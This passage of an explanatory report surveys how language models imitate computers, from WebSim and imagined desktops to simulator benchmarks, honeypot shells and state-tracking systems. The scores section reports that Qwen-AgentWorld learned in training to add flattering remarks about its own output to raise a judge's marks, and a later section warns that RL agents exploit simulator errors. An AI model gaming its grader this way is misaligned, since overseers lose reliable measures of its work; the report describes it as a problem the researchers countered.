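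Bach called the drawing one of the first undeniable expressions of AI creativity, because the model had found a way around its inability to make the picture. He was more cautious about the caption, which he thought the model might have copied, perhaps word for word, from similar websites. The page fits that explanation, since the caption uses wording found on many real sites and describes the photograph that would appear on one of them. The model had to work out the drawing itself by choosing coordinates for each shape, and nothing made it adjust the caption to match.

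The cat is crude because a 2024 model drew it, and a current model given the same address could draw a far better one. Willison wrote in late 2026 that the newest text models were much better at visual design, and that he now found the pictures they define in code more useful than those from dedicated image generators.

### Environments that pretend to change

Bach thought that WorldSim and WebSim mattered because they moved attention from agents to environments. He credited the chatbot format, in which the model plays a character to talk to, with much of ChatGPT's success because it made GPT-3 useful in people's daily work, but he also thought it made the model hard to use as anything else. WebSim restored some of the flexibility of GPT-3, which could simulate an operating system or an application as easily as it could a person.

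He says these systems "pretend to be complex software". They produce the user interface on the spot, along with much of the state behind it. When something is supposed to change dramatically, the model will "pretend that there was this transition" and make up a new state. In the Twitter demo, for example, none of the 100,000 steps took place, but the model wrote a scene with humans in it as though they had.

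A pretended transition can still produce the correct state. In 2022, ChatGPT correctly printed "go go" for Neal's altered program without running it. Bach's word describes how the model gets to a new state but doesn't indicate how often that state matches the one a real machine would have reached. The word also doesn't apply to everything in WebSim. When Haisfield drew on the Figma clone, the browser carried out each change.

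WorldSim is also harder than WebSim to place on the environment side of Bach's division, because in the session that eggsyntax posted, the same model simulated both the computer and most of its user's actions. If Malhotra had typed nothing more, the model could presumably have kept exploring its own simulated disk.

Bach went further and compared a language model to a CPU. A CPU takes simple commands, while the model takes complicated ones in ordinary language and turns them into a working state. The comparison describes the experience of using WebSim well. But programmers can build on a CPU because the same instruction always does the same thing, whereas WebSim gave two users different pages for the same address. Bach thought the technology was at an early stage. He expected it to become generative AI's equivalent of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, and to need many details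 fixed before everyone could use it.

He also wondered how long it would last. Using Claude for something like WebSim felt "too good to be true" to him because he expected the large companies to keep their best systems for themselves and give everyone else a childproof version.

### Anthropic's own imaginary desktop

About a year and a half later, in September 2025, Anthropic itself offered a product of this kind, Imagine with Claude, as a five-day trial for subscribers to its expensive Max plan. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, no function was "predetermined" and no code was written in advance. In Anthropic's demonstration, described in BGR's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Launches With A Surprise Experiment*, someone asked for William Shakespeare's computer. Claude drew a desktop and wrote the code behind each menu item only when the user clicked on it.

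Stefan Wintermeyer tested it for the German technology site heise in *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*. Claude controlled the desktop through tools, such as commands to open a window or replace part of a page. When Wintermeyer asked for a terminal, he got a window in which `ls` and similar commands worked on files that Claude was making up. If he created, changed or deleted a file there, an imitation of Finder, the Mac's file manager, showed the change at the same time.

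The second window probably makes the imaginary disk easier to keep consistent as well as more convincing. In the 2022 terminal, a deletion produced no output. Here Claude has to update the Finder window immediately after a deletion, which records the folder's new state in the transcript, as the prompt lines in Neal's session recorded the current folder.

Wintermeyer also ran into a problem that the old terminal never had. Part of the desktop's state is in the browser instead of the transcript, so Claude may have to deal with things it has never seen described. When he asked it to remove the yellow notes from the starting desktop, which were elements of the web page in his browser, Claude wrote in its displayed reasoning that it had no information about what was on the screen. It guessed at the labels a programmer might have given such notes and sent three commands to delete anything with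 those labels, which removed the notes. When Wintermeyer repeated the test on a fresh desktop, Claude sometimes failed.

After that one request, the counter stood at 15,000 of the 100,000 tokens available. When a session reached the limit, the user had to restart. Claude made a digital clock from one prompt, but an analogue clock took three more before it worked. For a database of ten years of lottery numbers, Claude searched the real web and put the results into an application, so this desktop could display real data and invented files in the same sort of window.

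Anthropic later brought the feature into ordinary chats for all users, according to AInauten's brief news item *Anthropic Brings Imagine with Claude to Every Chat for Live Apps*. There it makes small temporary tools and charts to go with an answer, rather than an entire invented computer.

### The idea in 2026

People still rebuild the original WebSim. *LLM Navigator* (2026), a post from May, describes a browser built at a Mistral hackathon in Tokyo that "doesn't use the internet". The browser prompts a language model for a page's HTML and for the CSS that controls its appearance. When the user clicks a link, the prompt also includes the page that contained the link.

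This helps the model keep each new page consistent with the last. If an invented shop sells three kinds of tea, the page for one of them can show the same price. But the post mentions only the previous page, so after two clicks the first page may no longer be in the request, and the model could change the shop's name. When the user types a new address, the model has even less context.

*LLM Navigator*'s maker tried an image generator for the pictures, but it quickly used up all the available credits. A second request to a model now draws most of them as vector graphics, which is faster and cheaper. Claude had drawn its square cat as vector graphics in 2024 because it had no other way to make a picture. One sample page is a Twitter account for William Shakespeare.

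WebSim has become more of a tool for making and sharing projects. South Park Commons' *Websim*, an investor's page that lists Max Bittker as a third founder, still calls it the web browser for your imagination. But Websim's *The Guide* describes a homepage of finished projects, which users make by prompting a model of their choice from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Each project has source code and a version history. Other people can copy and develop it, and its owner can adopt their changes.

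A project can also have a real database, which stores what users post, such as forum messages, and lets the owner delete entries or ban people. A model can still make up text while the page is running, but this is now one of several optional features, and the guide suggests it for chatrooms and story generators. For multiplayer projects, the guide recommends telling the model to "sanitize all user inputs". This precaution, unnecessary when the server was imaginary, is a standard defence against visitors who try to slip their own code into a page.

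WorldSim has changed less but matters less to Nous Research, the company that made it. It is still listed first on Nous's *Simulators* page, ahead of three later experiments, but the company's current description of itself doesn't mention it. The top product on Nous's *Hermes Agent* page is an autonomous agent that runs on the user's own server, remembers what it learns and works in a real terminal.

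## How closely models imitate real computers, measured

Most pages on WebSim have no real counterpart, so nobody can check how accurate they are. Some researchers need an imagined computer they can check, because they want to use it to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. An agent that practises in a terminal where wrong commands work will learn the wrong commands. Since 2024, researchers have compared thousands of model replies with what the real system returned.

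*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, built from text games. Games are convenient because their code tracks every object and so provides the correct result of each action. The paper tested how well GPT-4 predicted these results and found it "an unreliable world simulator". GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later researchers have tested newer models, trained some specifically for simulation, and moved from games to terminals, websites and phones.

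### Predicting a reply and replaying the commands

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in five text environments. Each model received a real session up to some point and the next action, then predicted the environment's reply. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest overall of the seven models tested without extra training, and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers trained on recorded sessions.

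| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.73 | 77.04 | 99.87 |
| SciWorld (a science laboratory) | 56.83 | 73.08 | 98.60 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.70 | 49.12 | 70.60 |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 58.80 | 56.65 | 79.05 |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 48.90 |

Exact matching is a strict test because it marks a model wrong for describing the correct state in different words. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35.09% on ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 45.20%. With three examples, GPT-5 scored 67.13% and GPT-4o-mini scored 63.79%. The examples probably taught GPT-5 the environment's stock phrases as much as its rules.

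Training helped far more, but the near-perfect scores also depended on what the researchers told the model. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, they gave it a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as what's inside a closed drawer. In WebShop, the model had to guess which products a search would find, much as ChatGPT had to guess what was on DeepMind's careers page.

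A simulator can also get most replies right and still mislead an agent, so Li and colleagues added a replay test. Suppose an agent completes 60 out of 100 tasks in the real environment. It then attempts the same tasks in the simulation, and the researchers run the commands from those attempts in the real environment. If 45 of these replays complete their task, the consistency ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. The number of tasks the agent seemed to complete in the simulation doesn't affect the ratio.

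The trained Qwen model's ratio, averaged over seven agents, was 0.96 on ALFWorld and 0.67 on WebShop. Li and colleagues blame the invented search results for most of the difference. When they started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depends on the agent. GPT-4o-mini's ratio on WebShop was only 0.16, but it completed so few tasks there (about 6%) that this figure is based on only a few cases. A weak agent tries odd actions, and the training sessions all came from the stronger GPT-4o. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on sessions from four agents, not including GPT-4o-mini, raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81.

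Without training, a model can do very badly on the same test. Long and colleagues prompted a model to imitate ALFWorld, and their agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation, compared with 93% in the real environment. When they replayed the simulated sessions in the real environment, only 3% succeeded. In one simulated session, the agent tried to `put` a box of tissues somewhere. ALFWorld uses `move` instead of `put`, so the command should have done nothing. But the simulator reported that the box was in place and continued to treat it as there for the rest of the session, so someone reading only the transcript might not have noticed the error.

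### What has to match

Text games have few commands and fixed wording. A real terminal also prints process numbers, dates and the names of files that nobody has mentioned, and no model could predict all of these exactly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduces AgentWorldBench, a benchmark that allows for this. Its 2,170 samples cover terminals, software engineering, web search, calls to outside tools, Android phones, websites and desktop computers, with screens represented as structured text.

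The Qwen Team had agents work through tasks on real systems and recorded every reply from those systems. In each sample, the model gets a recording up to one command and has to predict the system's reply. The history is always real, so the model's mistakes can't build up as ChatGPT's did in Neal's session. This makes the test easier than running a whole imagined machine.

A second model, GPT-5.2, then compares the prediction with the real reply and marks it from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

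- Format: does the layout follow the real system's conventions?
- Factuality: are the stated facts, such as a file's contents, correct?
- Consistency: does the reply agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- Realism: does it behave the way the real system does?
- Quality: is it complete without being padded?

The judge's instructions for terminals divide output into three kinds. The examples in the last column come from the 2022 sessions.

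| Kind of output | What the judge requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the session, such as a calculation or a file the user wrote | An exact match | The "go go" printed by Neal's altered program |
| Already on the machine, such as old files and software versions | The right format and a plausible value | The folders in Degrave's home folder |
| Produced by the moment, such as times and process numbers | A valid format and range | The milliseconds reported by `ping` |

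The requirements for an item can change during a session. The first listing of an old folder only has to be plausible, but the second has to be consistent with the first.

### The scores

Each score is the average of the judge's five marks, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 59% of the replies were right. The table shows a selection of scores from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, including those for both sizes of the team's own model and the general models they were built from.

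| Model | Terminal | Search | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 | 35.14 | 56.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 37.26 | 58.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.30 | 30.81 | 54.74 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 37.82 | 58.71 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46.13 | 25.98 | 47.73 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 53.96 | 36.69 | 56.39 |

The best Terminal score was 59.18 and the best Search score was 37.82. A terminal session contains much of what the model needs to predict the next reply, whereas search results depend on what is on the web that day. The same weakness shows up in the scores for the five dimensions, where all three judges rated factuality lowest and format and consistency highest.

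The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but GPT-5.2 was the strictest. A more lenient judge would have given the same replies higher scores, so the scores are better for comparing models than for deciding whether an imitation is good enough.

Qwen-AgentWorld's narrow lead should also be treated with some caution, because the team trained the model with rewards based on the same five dimensions. During training, the model learned to add favorable remarks about its own output to the simulation, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised its scores. The team responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules and telling the judge to give no credit for such remarks where an exact match was required.

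A separate set of tests, checked mostly by small programs, measured the percentage of replies that were correct. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 72.93%. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld got 67.12%. The report describes this as second place, but its table lists two Claude models with higher scores. For terminals, GPT-5.4 correctly reproduced 88.7% of errors, such as the message for a missing file. But when the reply depended on something that had changed several turns earlier, no model got more than 56.1% right. Neal had found the same weakness in ChatGPT using a few files.

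Newer models haven't changed the Terminal score much. In October 2026, Long and colleagues ran the benchmark with its original prompt and judge as a baseline for their own system. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 60.65, slightly above the June record.

Training on terminals alone improved the other kinds of imitation as well. The Qwen Team took a model with no simulator training and gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and receives a reward for good ones, using only terminal sessions:

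| Kind of environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team concludes that the model learned general facts about environments, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. That may be partly right, but the other three scores rose within the first ten steps, which is very quick for learning how systems behave. The model may mainly have learned that the task was to reason about the state and then write only the output, without a helpful assistant's usual additions. Practice at imitating terminals would also teach it to do this when imitating search engines.

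### A pass-or-fail test

With partial credit, a reply that has the right layout and style but one wrong number may get good marks, even though an agent that relies on the number will fail. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) give no partial credit in *GlobeBench*. They ran the final action of each of 1,632 sessions on real software or on a small simulator with fixed rules, and a model passes only if its whole reply agrees with the result. Agreement is checked by fixed rules in clear cases and by a language model in the others.

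GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57% of the items, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.35%, but it refused 675 items, nearly all because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and each refusal counted as a failure. It passed about 45% of the items it didn't refuse, so its fidelity may be much closer to Astra's than their overall scores are. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.46%, less than most of the general models did. There were 631 items that no model passed.

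When models failed, they most often gave a reply in the right general form but with a wrong value. In one game, the player had used up a quota for making things, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed. That was reasonable given only the last command, but the game had set the limit eleven turns earlier.

Success depended heavily on what the action changed:

| Effect of the action | Average success of 20 models |
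|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 43.49% |
| Changes one thing that it names | 27.12% |
| Changes several things that it names | 27.54% |
| Also changes something that it doesn't name | 5.10% |

In Linux terms, `cat notes.txt` changes nothing and `rm notes.txt` deletes the file it names. `userdel -r anna` names only a user but also deletes her home folder, so a later listing must omit files the command didn't name.

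The 5.10% partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Nearly all the items in that row are long audits, in which the model has to report many values at the end of a session and one wrong value fails the whole reply. The audits may also make long sessions look harder than they are. Average success was 42.3% when the deciding event was at most 40 turns back and 11.4% when it was further back, but the gap disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same pattern. For actions that changed nothing, the models did about as well after 40 turns as before.

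The models seem able to find an old fact in a long transcript, but they have more trouble with a value that the transcript never states. In one audit, a number that decided who could approve a request was silently set or changed 49 times over 720 turns, and the system never printed it. Astra correctly worked out that it was 89. Grok got 262, then applied the approval rules correctly to the wrong number and denied a request it should have allowed. Astra still failed 20 of the 76 audits of this type.

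One fault of the 2022 terminal, returning errors for commands that should have worked, has almost disappeared. In *GlobeBench*, the models predicted an error in only 1.21% of cases where the action actually worked.

These percentages probably understate how well the same models would imitate ordinary Linux. Commands such as `ls` and `cat` are common in the models' training data, but 955 of the items used a simulator whose rules the researchers had written themselves, so the models had to learn those rules from the session.

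### Training agents on imitations

The Qwen Team's experiments suggest that models' imitations can be useful for training, even though the best model fails half of such a test. The most successful of the experiments used search, the kind of environment that models imitate worst.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes 1,000 fictional worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but made-up phone models. Qwen-AgentWorld acted as the search engine and wrote all the results and pages. Its instructions were to "tease information without fully answering", so that the agent had to open pages or search again.

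Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to learn to search. It was also less likely to pick up false beliefs about the real world, as it might if a simulator made up plausible answers to real questions.

The team then tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require filling in tables with facts from the real web. Wrong and missing cells both lower the scores below.

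| Agent | Before | After fictional training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.02 | 50.31 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.11 | 73.98 |

Another copy of the smaller agent, trained with a live search engine for the same 60 steps, reached 45.6. The agent trained with fictional results went from opening 2.5 full pages per task on average to 4.0, while the one trained with real results dropped to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information to answer the question. Some of the advantage of fictional results therefore comes from deliberately making the task harder. Training with a live search engine whose summaries are cut short might also teach an agent to open more pages.

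Low Search scores on AgentWorldBench largely reflect wrong facts about the real web. A fictional web avoids this problem, though its pages still need to agree with the database and with one another. An agent can learn how to search from these pages even if they are all false.

A loose imitation taught the agent little when the details of a system mattered more. The team also used Qwen-AgentWorld to imitate outside tools, such as databases and file stores. Without special instructions, this training slightly lowered the score on one test of tool use, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions described the hidden state and specified which errors the simulator should introduce, the score rose to 36.1%. The choice of simulator also mattered. In 4,000 simulated environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents, training with Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator raised one benchmark score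 from 47.9 to 55.0, while training with the general model Qwen3.6-Plus left it almost unchanged at 47.8.

Saban and colleagues warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit a simulator's mistakes. An agent rewarded in the inaccurate ALFWorld simulation would learn to use `put` every time. Such exploitation can't explain the Qwen Team's gains, which were measured outside the simulation, but those tests don't show which bad habits the agents also learned.

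A simulator can also help an agent that has finished training. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had the agent use their simulator to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.73% to 33.33%. The stronger GPT-5 gained only about two points. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell to 25.60%.

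Learning to predict a terminal can also make a model better at using one. When the Qwen Team trained a model only to predict a terminal's replies, its success rate on real terminal tasks rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would fix this and tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted that the rejection would happen before the server looked at the route, so it changed the list of accepted addresses.

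### Imitation shells as decoys

Security teams want imitation computers for a different purpose, as decoys that answer an intruder's commands. A real computer answers perfectly, but the intruder may break out of it or use it to attack someone else. Cowrie, an established decoy program, can avoid this danger by answering from rules and a fake file system, but someone has to write a rule by hand for everything it imitates. A language model can attempt a reply to any command without running it, and a small model can do this cheaply on the security team's own hardware.

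Decoys are also easier to get right than training environments in one respect, because an intruder who has never seen the machine can't tell whether its old files and software versions are correct. Output that has to match exactly is the most likely to give the decoy away.

To train such a model, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025), in *ShIOEnv*, generated commands, ran each one on a small virtual machine and reset the machine afterwards. They recorded the printed output, any error messages, the code that tells other programs whether the command succeeded, and a list of changes to the machine's files and settings, including changes that printed nothing.

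Commands with random options mostly produce the same few error messages, so the researchers used the manual pages of 86 Linux commands to write grammars that generate only valid options. They also measured whether each option made a difference. In `uname -a -s -r`, for example, `-a` already prints everything, so removing the other two changes nothing. A model trained on 100,000 commands from the grammars gave exact answers more often than one trained on 500,000 random commands.

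The test used 357 commands that intruders had typed into decoy computers. Before comparing the outputs, the researchers replaced numbers with markers, so that a different process number wouldn't count as an error.

| System | Exact matches | Similarity of output | Overlap of state changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.165 | 0.345 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 0.247 | 0.593 | 0.570 |
| CodeT5, trained on the recordings | 0.457 | 0.735 | 0.578 |

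CodeT5, with only 220 million parameters, clearly beat the larger GPT-4.1-mini on output, but the two were almost equal on state changes. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small, older model, and the comparison includes no leading model from 2026. The result shows that recordings of one machine help a very small model imitate that machine, but not how well a much stronger model would do with only a description.

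Much of a command's output never changes, so Ragsdale and Boppana, in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (November 2026), had a model write only the parts that vary. They compared 18.7 million recorded outputs and made templates from the text that each type of command always prints, with gaps for the rest. When a new command comes in, one model chooses a template and another fills in the gaps. If the real output is `size=128`, the software copies `size=` and the second model writes only `128`.

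They measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the prediction into the real output:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer text

Templates raised the average similarity across five small models and 1,000 commands from 0.789 to 0.808. A perfect choice of template would have given 0.824. GPT-4o-mini, which had only a description of the machine, scored 0.488, and Cowrie scored 0.354.

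The gain is small because the templates supply the part that models already do well. The models filled gaps of up to 16 characters with a similarity of 0.860, but this fell to 0.510 for gaps of more than 256. Wrong values can also score highly on this measure. A prediction of `size=129` for `size=128` scores 0.875 because only one of its eight characters is wrong.

An intruder who types several commands would test these small models harder than either study does, because both studies score one command at a time. The template system cannot carry a change over to the next command. It could correctly print nothing in reply to `touch test.txt`, which creates a file, and then leave `test.txt` out of the next listing.

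## Storing the machine's state outside the model

Suppose someone using an imagined terminal deletes a file with `rm report.txt`, which prints nothing. If they type `cat report.txt` many turns later, the terminal should reply that there is no such file. Long and colleagues use this example to explain why a simulator needs more than a transcript. Neal had the opposite problem in 2022, when ChatGPT left his files out of its listings although nobody had deleted them.

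Three systems from 2025 and 2026 give a simulator something besides the transcript for tracking the machine's state. In Trace2Env, a language model updates a written record of the machine. In Web World Models, ordinary program code updates the state. NeuralOS keeps the state as a block of numbers inside a neural network. This avoids depending on an ever-growing transcript, though the state isn't outside the model as a file would be.

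### Trace2Env's written record

Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env for systems that can no longer be run but whose past sessions were recorded. A language model reads the recordings once and turns them into a "worldbook". The worldbook for the terminal, made from 20 sessions with 334 turns, lists the possible actions and 29 things about the machine that can change, including its files, its installed programs and the current folder. It also contains the recorded exchanges word for word, general rules that the model inferred from them, and references to the sessions that support each rule.

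The worldbook describes how such machines behave, but not what is on a particular one. An old recording of someone displaying `report.txt` shows what `cat` output looks like, but it isn't evidence that the file exists in the current session. Trace2Env therefore keeps a separate record of the current session's state, along with a log of its commands and outputs. The record is incomplete, so a file with no entry is treated as unknown rather than absent.

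The deleted file would pass through the system like this:

1. **Lookup.** The user types `rm report.txt`. The software finds the worldbook's entries on `rm` and gives them to the model with the current record. The model can request more before it answers.
2. **Proposal.** The model proposes an output, which is just a new prompt, and a change to the record. The change should mark the file as absent, because merely erasing its entry would make its existence unknown.
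3. **Check.** Ordinary code tries the change on a copy of the record. It checks that the worldbook allows this item to change, that the new value is of the right type, and that the result breaks no known constraint.
4. **Commit.** The code saves the new record and adds the command and output to the log.
5. **Later use.** When the user types `cat report.txt`, the model can see in the record that the file is gone, however long ago that happened. The worldbook may supply the wording of the error.

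The weak point is the model's proposal, because the check can catch a badly formed change but not a missing one. If the model leaves out the deletion, the code will keep a record in which the report still exists. Rules could prevent this by specifying what `rm` does, but only 3 of the 12 candidate rules for the terminal were well enough supported for the software to execute, so the model had to infer most changes itself. When the check rejects a change, the software discards it by default but still prints the proposed output.

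### What the record contributed

Long and colleagues tested Trace2Env on nine environments. In seven of them, a judge used AgentWorldBench's scoring to compare single predicted outputs with the real ones. Four of the seven came from that benchmark, and the other three were a diet planner, an online shop and an employee benefits portal.

| System | Average, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
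|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 69.51 | 68.71 | 55.76 | 60.65 |
| Worldbook added to the prompt | 74.35 | 74.86 | 59.07 | 65.24 |
| Trace2Env | 75.94 | 75.75 | 65.42 | 64.12 |

Most of the average gain came from the worldbook, which helped even as extra text in an ordinary prompt. Removing only the state record from the full system lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal score by 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the loss is hard to distinguish from noise. But this test can show little benefit from a state record, because the model still receives the whole real history with every question and the record mostly repeats that history.

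Storing the state outside the model can still help when the relevant fact is buried in earlier output. In one session, the agent had installed a statistics package, and the screen had listed everything that came with it. Later the agent installed pandas, a library for handling data. The correct output listed pandas and two supporting packages that weren't yet on the machine. With the ordinary prompt, the model listed only pandas. Trace2Env's record showed which packages were already present, and its worldbook contained a similar installation, so the model listed all three with the right version numbers.

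In the other two environments, whole sessions were tested by replay. In ALFWorld, 85% of Trace2Env's sessions passed, compared with only 3% of those from an ordinary prompt. The agent's rate in the real environment was 93%. In SciWorld, the share rose from 45% with an ordinary prompt to 60% with Trace2Env, compared with 85% in the real environment.

Trace2Env also handled the box of tissues correctly. When the agent tried the invalid command `put`, Trace2Env returned "Nothing happens." The agent checked what it was carrying and found it still had the box. It then asked for help, learned the right command was `move`, and completed the task.

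These replays are much better evidence for Trace2Env than the single outputs are, but they don't isolate the record's effect, because Long and colleagues report no replay with the record switched off. The ALFWorld worldbook, built from 40 successful sessions, already contained the reply to invalid commands and the help menu, which might have been enough to prevent the `put` error. The record itself kept the box in the agent's hands afterwards.

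Trace2Env is also expensive. Each terminal output took five calls to GPT-5.6 Sol on average and cost about 19 cents, compared with one call and 4 cents for the ordinary prompt. At 19 cents per output, a session as long as Neal's would cost around $15.

### Web World Models: code decides, the model describes

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, take the decision about what changes away from the language model. They divide a world's state into a part that code controls, called physics, and a part that the model writes, called imagination. After each action a, the code computes the new physics first:

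new physics = f(old physics, a)

The model then writes a description to fit the result. The physics controls players' money and the locks on doors, so nothing the model writes can let a player spend money they don't have.

The seven demonstrations are mostly atlases and games, and none is a terminal, but the same division between code and model would also work for `report.txt`. The code would keep a list of files, `rm` would delete a file from the list, and `cat` would check the list before calling the model. The model would be needed only to make up the report's text the first time someone opened it.

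The code and the model exchange data in fixed formats. A planet, for example, must have a biome and a hazard, each given as text. The code can reject a planet with no hazard, but it can't check whether lava makes sense on an ice world.

The remaining problem is making an invented place look the same on a second visit. Feng and colleagues want worlds too large for every description to be stored, so they apply a hash function to a place's coordinates. The function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. They use this number as a seed, the starting value from which a computer calculates a series of random-looking numbers. A language model uses such numbers to choose each token. If its probabilities and its random numbers are the same on both visits, it will write the same description again without a saved copy.

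This works only if the model's sampling can be repeated exactly. The service that runs the model has to accept a seed and keep exactly the same version available. The prompt has to match to the character. The rounding has to match too, because graphics processors can add up the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the probabilities. Suppose the seed supplies the number 0.5000, and the model writes that the sky is red whenever this number is below the probability of "red". If that probability is 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in the next, the sky changes from red to some other colour, and everything the model writes after that follows from a different sentence.

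Feng and colleagues say that their method gives objects permanence "with no storage cost", but they report no test of how often a description repeats. One of their demonstrations, Galaxy Travel Atlas, saves its generated text in files labelled by seed, to avoid paying for the model again. A saved description stays the same even if the model would have written a different one the second time. The seed more dependably reproduces the galaxy's layout and each planet's type and dangers, because ordinary code calculates those.

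Because the prompt includes the state, changing one detail of a place can also change others. If a visitor takes a lamp from a room, the code removes the lamp and the model gets a different prompt on the next visit. Even with the same seed, the model might now describe different wallpaper. Hashing the location is therefore enough only for places that nobody has altered, unless the software also saves the earlier description.

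In some of the demonstrations, the model adds rules to the simulated world as well as describing it. AI Alchemy is a game in which grains of different materials fall and react. When two materials meet and the game has no rule for them, a model proposes what they turn into, such as ash from life and fire. The game's code saves this as a rule and applies it from then on, so the reaction stays the same.

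Several of the demonstrations continue with prewritten text if the model is unavailable. This reliability requires a programmer to provide for each kind of action in advance. That is manageable for a card game, but Linux has thousands of commands, and the 2022 terminal appealed to people because it would respond to any of them.

### NeuralOS: the state as a block of numbers

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a desktop with windows and a mouse pointer. For each new picture of the screen, a recurrent network updates a fixed-size set of numbers, using the previous picture and the latest mouse movement, click or key press. A diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise, then draws the new picture from those numbers.

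This has the same form as the rule for a real computer, (s′, o) = f(s, c), except that the network learned its f from recordings and nobody can read its s. The set of numbers also uses the same amount of memory however long the session lasts. An earlier version with a transformer needed more memory with every frame and ran out of memory on the longest test.

For training data, Rivard and colleagues recorded Ubuntu desktops with four applications: a file manager, a trash folder, a terminal and Firefox. They made 120,000 recordings with random input and 2,000 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet operated the desktop. Each recording lasted 30 seconds, for a total of about 1,000 hours.

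They needed the random input because a model trained only on Claude's sessions closed a window when the cursor reached its close button, even without a click. Claude presumably rarely moved the cursor there except to click, so its recordings had few examples of the cursor passing over the button while the window stayed open. The random movements supplied more. This may not have fully fixed the problem, since the finished system still had trouble when the cursor moved to a "Close Tab" button without clicking.

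Most frames differ from the one before only in the position of the cursor, which NeuralOS placed to within about two pixels. Rivard and colleagues therefore tested state changes separately, using moments when much of the screen changed, such as when an application opened. They sorted these changes into 73 kinds, and NeuralOS drew the right kind 37.7% of the time. Always choosing the most common kind would have scored 1.4%. Some mismatches weren't really errors, because the number of frames a window takes to open or close can vary.

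People who saw a NeuralOS clip beside a recording of the real desktop identified the real one only slightly more often than chance when the clips lasted up to 20 seconds. But they were watching someone else's session, and a person using NeuralOS could have recognized it by typing a word into its terminal, because it can't reliably draw typed characters.

That also rules out the `report.txt` test. The closest thing to it in the study was a test with a folder. The user created a folder, closed the file manager and opened it again after a delay:

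| Delay in frames | Folder created: NeuralOS showed it | No folder created: NeuralOS showed none |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 52% | 97% |
| 128 | 60% | 100% |
| 256 | 62% | 98% |

In the training data, such delays lasted only eight frames, so the model learned to carry the information further than its examples required. The right-hand column also shows that it wasn't drawing folders at random. But after 256 frames, which is only 17 seconds at the speed of the recordings, NeuralOS had lost the folder in almost four out of ten cases.

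Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS to imitate Doom, a 1993 shooting game that was never installed on the recorded computers. They pasted a Doom icon into pictures of the desktop, added invented double-clicks, and spliced in footage from a research version of the game with its matching key presses. Each sequence ended with the Escape key and a return to the desktop. After training on these edited recordings, NeuralOS could simulate launching the game, responding to the player's controls and closing it.

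### Successors in 2026

In *Neural Computers* (2026), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues also kept the state inside the network, and they want such a network to eventually replace the computer. The group, from Meta AI and KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, trained separate video models on desktops and terminals. They trained one terminal model on about 1,100 hours of public recordings and another on scripted sessions. The second model drew 54% of characters and 31% of whole lines correctly.

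The model got only 4% of simple arithmetic problems right. With rewritten prompts, the score rose to 83%, but those prompts could contain the answer. Zhuge and colleagues therefore treat the rise as evidence that the model can draw what a prompt specifies, not that it did the arithmetic. The experiments also used short clips and prerecorded input, so they provide little evidence about whether a deleted file would stay deleted through a long session.

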